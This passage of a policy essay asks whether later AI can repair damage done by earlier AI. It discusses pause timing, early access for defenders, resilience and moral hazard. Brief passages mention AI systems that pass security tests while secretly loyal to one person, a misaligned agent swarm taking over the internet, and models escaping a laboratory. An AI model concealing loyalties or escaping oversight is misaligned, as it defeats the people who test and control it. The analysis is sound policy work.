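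The treatment of AI systems is harder to classify. Something has *moral status* if its interests matter for their own sake, and nobody knows whether any AI system has it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that questions about AI welfare would be much easier to answer if someone could prove whether digital beings were conscious. Later AI might help settle whether they are. But if some systems can already suffer, companies could do enormous harm by running millions of copies in the meantime. By the time anyone knew, they might also have built their businesses on treating the systems badly.

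Granting extensive rights now could be a mistake too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving every copy of an AI a vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. More freedom might also help a misaligned AI take over, though it might instead give AI systems less reason to try. People can therefore leave the full system of rights until later, but they should now adopt protections that take little effort and can be reversed. For example, they could require that any AI that may be conscious be able to express its interests accurately and refuse some tasks. People who ask an AI for advice on this subject should remember that it may have a stake in the answer.

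Concentration of power meets none of the conditions for leaving a problem to later AI. A small group could take control before superintelligence exists and might never give it back. Courts and legislatures take years to reform, and the group would not want to use its AI to remove itself from power. Ordinary people might also lose much of their bargaining power. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* predicts that human labor would soon become worthless, in which case workers could no longer resist a government by going on strike.

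Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup have to be in place before it happens, so they can't be left to later AI. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* warns that the head of an AI project could build military robots that pass security tests but are secretly loyal to that person and later carry out a coup. It recommends checking systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

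### The case for waiting

Early work can also be a waste. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord described people as nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or do what others would soon have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much if done too early. Money, skills and influence keep their value better, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter.

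Advanced AI makes this argument much stronger. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, researchers at Forethought guess that the capacity for research on AI strategy will be a hundred times greater in about five years, though it could take anywhere from one and a half to 15. They recommend putting off questions about later stages, such as how to govern space, unless there is a specific reason to start now. They would still put a little effort into many of these questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

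Premature decisions can also lock in mistakes. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people didn't know what the vouchers were worth and sold them for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments that divide the resources of space now, before anyone understands their value, could make a similar mistake.

Economists have a general argument for delaying decisions that are hard to reverse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, explains that a company should usually demand more than a small expected profit before making a permanent commitment, since it may learn something important by waiting. A small trial lets it learn without committing. But waiting has this benefit only if the company can still choose later.

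### A thousand years of work in a month

Suppose finding a treatment for a disease would take 100 researchers ten years. If AI arrives in five years and can do the work in a month, starting now achieves almost nothing, because the researchers will be only halfway through when it arrives. But if the AI takes 20 years to arrive, starting now produces the treatment ten years sooner. Starting now therefore saves five years on average if the two dates are equally likely, and one year if the chance of early arrival is 90 percent.

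A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* made essentially the same calculation. A 50 percent chance that AI will do the work in time only halves the value of doing it now, and a 90 percent chance cuts it to about a tenth. Some projects are more than twice as valuable as others, so an important one may be worth starting even if AI will probably make it obsolete. The authors replied that it is often reasonable to be more than 90 percent sure. For example, people living before the industrial revolution could have predicted that there would be much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

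The commenter still doubted that such confidence was often justified, partly because AI might become good at engineering long before it became good at philosophy. The alignment experiments somewhat support this doubt, since AI agents did best on problems where a test could score their work.

Now suppose the 1,000 expert-years of work are needed to design a treaty for sharing power between two rival countries. Five years from now, AI could draft it in a month, but if one country pulls far ahead in the fourth year, that country will have no reason to sign. If diplomats could agree now on a rough treaty with 60 percent of the benefits of a perfect one, waiting would be better only if the chance of signing the perfect one later were above 60 percent. A rough treaty can also include a date for revising it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories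 didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove.

Governments could lose the choice whether to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways this might happen and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. A leading model may take 10,000 or more specialized chips to train but only a few to run, so it is much harder to control once it exists. If someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, deleting it may not reassure rival governments, because nobody can easily prove that no copies remain. A government that waits for advice from better AI on whether to restrict AI may therefore get the right answer too late to act on it.

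### Technical and political problems

A problem is *technical* if people lack a good enough answer and finding one would mostly solve it. It is *political* if someone benefits from leaving the damage unrepaired and has the power to block a repair. For example, patients will want a cheap cure that AI finds for their disease, but a ruler who would lose power under a fairer constitution designed by AI will probably ignore it, however good it is.

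Many problems are both technical and political. Even medical research can run into politics, since a company that sells an expensive lifelong treatment may lobby against a cheap cure. Before deferring a problem, it helps to ask who would lose if the remedy worked and whether they could stop it. Waiting also gives power to whoever acts first. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, warns that governments that put it off may end up with infrastructure that is hard to change and rules that other countries wrote.

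AI could make some political problems easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but each struggles to check that the others are complying. AI systems could negotiate using each side's secrets, report only the agreement, and forget everything else. They could also help check that everyone kept to it. This would work best when both sides want a deal but don't trust each other.

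Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned and well tested. *Reflective* here means that the AI's values can change as it thinks about ethics. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* suggests that people ought to answer some questions themselves, even if AI could answer them well. Leaving decisions to an impartial AI would also be difficult in practice, because it would remove selfish rulers from power and those rulers would have to agree to it first.

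New wealth might persuade some people to accept a smaller share. If AI makes the world a hundred times richer, someone with a much smaller share could still have far more than they have today. But a ruler who already controls the AI and the wealth it produces doesn't need to accept less.

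## What the argument implies for strategy

People can agree that later AI will repair what earlier AI breaks and still disagree about what to do now. Some want to speed up AI to reach the remedy sooner. Others want to build defenses before the hazard arrives, give defenders first access to each new model, slow AI down, or prepare society to absorb the damage.

The US government has mostly chosen speed. President Trump met technology leaders at the White House in late September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

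Amodei also wants legislation. In November he proposed requiring AI companies to assess their risks, accept testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set a pace for the most advanced models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

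### What four months can buy

Suppose every month in which attackers can use a hazard carries a 0.2 percent chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. Attackers get the hazard four months after a leading laboratory does. People need one month to find and build a remedy and another 16 to deploy it. Attackers can therefore use the hazard for 1 + 16 − 4 = 13 months, and the risk is about 13 × 0.2, or 2.6 percent.

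If the laboratory keeps the capability from attackers for four more months while defenders continue working, the gap falls from 13 months to nine and the risk from 2.6 percent to 1.8 percent. If it delays finishing the model by four months, and nobody can start on the remedy without the model, the hazard and the remedy both arrive four months late, so the gap and the risk don't change.

Releasing the model later does help if people can deploy the remedy without it. Technicians can spend the four months replacing old equipment, so the remedy arrives on its original date while the hazard arrives late. The risk is then 1.8 percent again.

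| Change | Gap in months | Risk of irrecoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2.6% |
| Research and diffusion twice as fast, deployment unchanged | 14.5 | 2.9% |
| Everything twice as fast, including deployment | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| Attackers get the capability four months later | 9 | 1.8% |
| Hazard and remedy both four months later | 13 | 2.6% |
| Hazard four months later, deployment on schedule | 9 | 1.8% |
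| Deployment starts six months earlier | 7 | 1.4% |
| Society halves the monthly risk | 13 | 1.3% |

Nobody knows the monthly risk for any real hazard. But if the rate stays constant and low, doubling it doubles every figure in the last column and doesn't change the order of the policies.

Keeping a capability from attackers is feasible when very few organizations have it, can protect it from theft, and don't expect a rival to release something similar, but not when the danger comes from a simple technique that anyone can copy.

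If only a new model can find certain software flaws, delaying the model could realistically delay the fixes by just as long, because nobody knows what to fix until the model exists. A four-month delay is then slightly worse than useless if the fixes would also have protected people from other dangers, since those dangers last four months longer.

When a remedy already exists, people can keep deploying it whatever happens to AI. The move to post-quantum encryption is the clearest case, because organizations can already install the new standards. Often only part of the work can continue during a delay. If people can do two months' worth of deployment during a four-month delay, the gap is 11 months and the risk is 2.2 percent. People also have to keep working during the delay, but an organization that plans to finish just before the danger arrives may simply start four months later.

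People who want to accelerate through the danger need what the third row of the table describes, but faster AI alone may produce only what the second row describes.

### Building the defense first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technology development*, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so someone can support it without taking a view on whether technology as a whole should advance faster.

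In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer from those that defend people against it and those that replace it. For example, controls on a DNA-making machine can block dangerous sequences, a good mask can protect people if someone gets around those controls, and a method of making vaccines without live virus can replace one that needs it.

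Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the principle to a wider audience in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls his version *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Like people who want faster progress, Buterin thinks technology has mostly been good for humanity, but he wants to favor technologies that make defense easier, such as indoor air cleaning and more secure software. He also prefers defenses that don't require a central authority to decide who counts as a threat, because the authority could abuse that power.

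He is one of the best-known advocates of acceleration, but in a second essay, in January 2025, he considered what to do if dangerous AI arrived before the defenses were ready. He would first make people legally liable for harm from AI. If that looked too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them again every week.

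The obvious objection is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. AI that finds software flaws can be used to exploit them or fix them, and research on how viruses escape immunity can lead to better vaccines or more dangerous viruses. Even a purely defensive technology can encourage aggression. A country with a reliable missile shield, for example, might attack others because it no longer fears retaliation.

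One reply is that some technologies, such as air filters, help defenders far more than attackers, so funders can start with those. For technologies that help both, funders can compare how far each one brings forward the remedy and the hazard. A tool that brings the remedy forward by six months and the hazard by two still shortens the gap by four months, which cuts the risk in the example to 1.8 percent. People can also change the balance by how they release a tool, for example by sending maintainers finished patches.

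These replies are convincing for masks, encryption and patching tools, but much less so for a general AI model, which speeds up research on everything at once. When a company describes its next general model as a defensive technology, it should have to say which defense depends on the model and how much sooner people will have that defense.

### Early access as a policy

Giving defenders a model first applies the same principle to a technology that both attackers and defenders can use. The company granting access doesn't control how long the head start lasts, because it ends when a rival releases a similar model or someone steals the original. Project Glasswing's partners had a head start of about five or six months. If deploying defenses takes 16 months at a steady pace, defenders with a five-month head start will have protected only about 31 percent of systems when it ends.

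Someone also has to choose which defenders get the model. An AI company will naturally start with large organizations whose security teams can use it immediately. School districts, small businesses and people who maintain software alone in their spare time may get nothing. Even if the model were free, a clinic with nobody to run it would get little use from it.

Organizations outside the early-access program can end up slightly worse off than before. Suppose attackers have the staff to break into 50 of 1,000 similar organizations a year, so that each faces a 5 percent risk. If early access makes 100 of them secure and the attackers move on to the other 900, there are still 50 break-ins a year, and the risk for each of the 900 rises to about 5.6 percent.

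The result is much better if the 100 organizations make software that the other 900 use. One repair to a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. Early access should therefore go first to the suppliers that most people depend on, including unpaid ones, even if a wealthy bank would find more flaws in its own systems.

Concentrating the capability also gives a private company public responsibilities. The company decides which countries' power grids to protect first and which banks get an advantage over their competitors. Some of the defenders may also be attackers, since an intelligence agency can use a newly discovered flaw to protect its own government or to spy on another. Outsiders can check little of this while the model is secret.

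Temporary early access can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a new model comes out every four months and the same group gets each one five months before everyone else, that group will always have a model that nobody else has. Public rules for admission, places reserved for small maintainers, and a fixed end date for each program would reduce the problem, though the end date only helps if wider release is safe by then.

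### When a pause buys most

A pause can protect people in two ways. It gives them time to deploy remedies, as in the example above, and it gives safety researchers time to make the next AI system less dangerous. For safety research, Gan derives a simple expression for the value of a short pause, in hazard avoided per month:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge researchers gain in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly danger of continuing to run the present model. This knowledge reduces risk most when much danger lies ahead, and waiting adds the most risk when the present model is already dangerous.

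Gan applies this to an 18-month rush from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is about 0.002, so a one-month pause is worth 0.117 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The value of pausing falls as the rush continues, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good.

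The value of a pause depends heavily on how the company uses it. If the company moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research, the first month is worth 0.255 instead of 0.117. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, pausing stops being worthwhile after month 14.8. In Gan's scenario, a yearlong pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the freed computing power goes to safety.

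Delaying a pause can be better than starting it immediately if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early findings go out of date. Suppose research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin the yearlong pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. This gain is small, and a developer who misjudged the date might not get it.

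Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favors a much later pause. He often finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then wait briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after AGI is developed lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes he would even speed up development to reach that stage.

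Bostrom and Gan differ about when AI is most dangerous. Bostrom's model places most of the risk at launch, so a finished system is relatively safe to study before then. Gan's model includes danger from training each new model and from running it, which makes the period just before the end of the transition the worst time to pause. If an advanced system could escape from the laboratory or be stolen by spies, studying it before launch is less safe than Bostrom's model implies. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Systems short of superintelligence could pose that danger, and it would continue during a late pause.

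A developer also has to be able to stop when the time comes. The "sweet spot" for AI-assisted safety work may be short, and commercial pressure will be greatest when the product is nearly ready. In his analysis of safety testing, Bostrom suggests replacing a fixed launch date with a rule that lets developers launch sooner if a system passes its tests and makes them wait if it fails. He adds that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

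### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If governments exempt military projects, research may move to places with less public oversight. Some developers may move to less careful countries, and catching cheaters may require a powerful surveillance system. A brief pause could also become a permanent ban.

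Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause in AI development, so AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power makes people safer. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. The spare power therefore helps only if a rule stops developers from using it to go faster.

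A pause also can't last longer than the lead over rivals. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. Besides a full pause, the project suggests other ways to use that year. Governments could require companies to reserve at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. They could also make companies use models at least nine months old for their own AI research, or limit each company to a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month.

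A rule that reserves a fixed share of computing power for safety research is fairly easy to check, but the danger may still be high if that research turns out to be unproductive. A rule that limits risk controls the danger directly, but it requires someone to measure that danger, and it may delay AI for much longer than a year.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say that resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, is the most neglected part of the defense and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them from dangerous people.

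In the earlier example, resilience halves the monthly risk without shortening the gap. Resilience has an advantage when several gaps are open at once. If three hazards each carry a 0.2 percent monthly risk, removing one lowers the total monthly risk by 0.2 percentage points. Stored food, backup power and well-staffed hospitals might halve the risk from all three, which would lower the total by 0.3 points. They also help against hazards that nobody has predicted.

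Kapoor and colleagues think that AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and critics who concentrate on slowing the models both pay too little attention to the institutions that determine how AI affects people. In medicine, for example, many people stop after identifying slow clinical trials as the obstacle, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how researchers and regulators could make the trials faster without making them less reliable.

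Reform of this kind could do more than any change in the table above. If deployment took eight months instead of 16 and nothing else changed, the gap would fall from 13 months to five and the risk to 1 percent. But institutions usually change slowly, and the reforms themselves take time.

Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to set the pace even if AI keeps improving quickly. They support this with a test in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. The test is good evidence that agents were still weak at open-ended research, but it doesn't rule out dangerous progress through well-specified tasks, at which they are much better. It would therefore be risky to plan on institutions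 having decades to adapt.

Money for resilience is beginning to appear as the need for it grows. Woollaston reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. For example, a water company that lets AI control its pumps still needs employees who remember how to run them by hand.

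Because resilience helps only where survivors can rebuild, it can't replace alignment or a ban on something like mirror bacteria.

### When the argument excuses harm

Someone with good insurance may drive less carefully because the insurer will pay for a crash. Economists call this *moral hazard*. A promise that later AI will repair the damage can make AI companies less careful in the same way. They earn money from a model now, while the repairs come later and often fall to someone else, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

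Suppose a company can earn $1 billion by releasing a model early. The release would do $3 billion of damage to other people, but a $500 million repair program would prevent that damage. If the company must pay for the program first, it still makes $500 million and the damage is prevented. If it only has to promise a program, it can collect the $1 billion and then find reasons to delay.

Before a mining company digs, governments often make it set aside money to clean up the site. An AI company could likewise pay into a fund for software maintainers before each release, or buy insurance against the damage. Neither would be enough for an irrecoverable catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Governments have to limit that risk in advance.

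Better safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A laboratory that would never launch at a 20 percent risk might launch at 10 percent, so a technique that halved the risk could lead to a very dangerous launch that would not otherwise have happened.

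Many of the people who say AI will repair its own damage also profit from building it. They may still be right, and they often know the technology best, but they have an incentive to be optimistic about premises whose failure would hurt other people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does propose rules that would restrict his own company, however.

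Even generous funding for repairs can depend on the success of the business that creates the hazard. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth, for example, is its stake in OpenAI. If a disaster destroyed the company's value, the foundation would have less money for repairs just when people needed it.

The average length of the gap also doesn't show who suffers during it. Suppose a bank gets a remedy after three months and a rural clinic gets it after 30, and each faces a 0.2 percent chance of a ruinous attack every month until then. The bank's total risk is 0.6 percent and the clinic's is almost 6 percent. Patients who die because an attack closes the clinic will never benefit from the safer software that comes later, and people who already have the remedy may see little reason to speed its delivery to others.

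### People who die waiting

Stopping AI has victims too. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases expected life if

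(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be about 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, but Bostrom's fuller models also let people wait for the risk to fall. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains every year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live, which implies that about 2.5 percent of them die in that year, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After almost nine years the risk is 20 percent, and another year raises the chance of success only from 80 to 82 percent. That relative gain of 2.5 percent no longer exceeds the share of people who die during the wait.

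The 2.5 percent figure is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7 percent, although the death rate would rise as the people alive today grew older. Bostrom's method therefore supports longer waits than his figures suggest, even if only existing people count.

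The same reasoning applies to the four-month delay from the start of this section. Suppose, very generously, that AI would otherwise prevent every death as soon as it arrived. About 21 million people would then die because of the delay. If the delay cuts the chance of human extinction from 2.6 to 1.8 percent, it saves roughly 65 million lives on average, so it is worthwhile. But a delay that postpones the hazard and the remedy equally saves nobody, and could cause all 21 million deaths. To save as many lives as it loses, a four-month delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point.

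Critics mostly reject what Bostrom chose to measure. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper leaves out future generations, though many people alive today care about them. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population consents. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

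Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add that counting healthy years leaves out people's desire for their children to survive and the world to continue. Some fear outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter asks why the paper doesn't give more weight to medical research that could lengthen lives without superintelligence.

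Bostrom replies there that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethical theory, and that it is useful to work out what one part of a more complex view implies. He points out that voters and governments already care far more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. He also agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. But we can't use the calculation to decide whether it is right to risk the whole future for the benefit of people alive today, because it already assumes an answer.

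Interests differ even among living people. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. But poor people may also have the least protection during the dangerous period, so neither side of the debate can simply claim to speak for the worst off.

### What to ask before relying on the argument

A minister, regulator or company board may have to decide whether the promise of a later remedy is good enough to approve something dangerous now. They should ask for specific answers to these questions:

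1. What is the hazard, what is the remedy, and does the remedy really need more capable AI?
2. When will attackers be able to use the hazard, and when will 99 percent of the people who need the remedy have it?
3. Which of those dates does the proposed policy change, and by how much?
4. Could the damage be irrecoverable, and who agreed to accept that risk?
5. Who has already set aside the money to deploy the remedy, and will it still be there if the company fails?
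6. Who will be last to get the remedy, and what will protect them until then?
7. How many people will the alternative, including delay, leave without help?
8. What evidence would show that the plan is failing, and who has the power to stop it?
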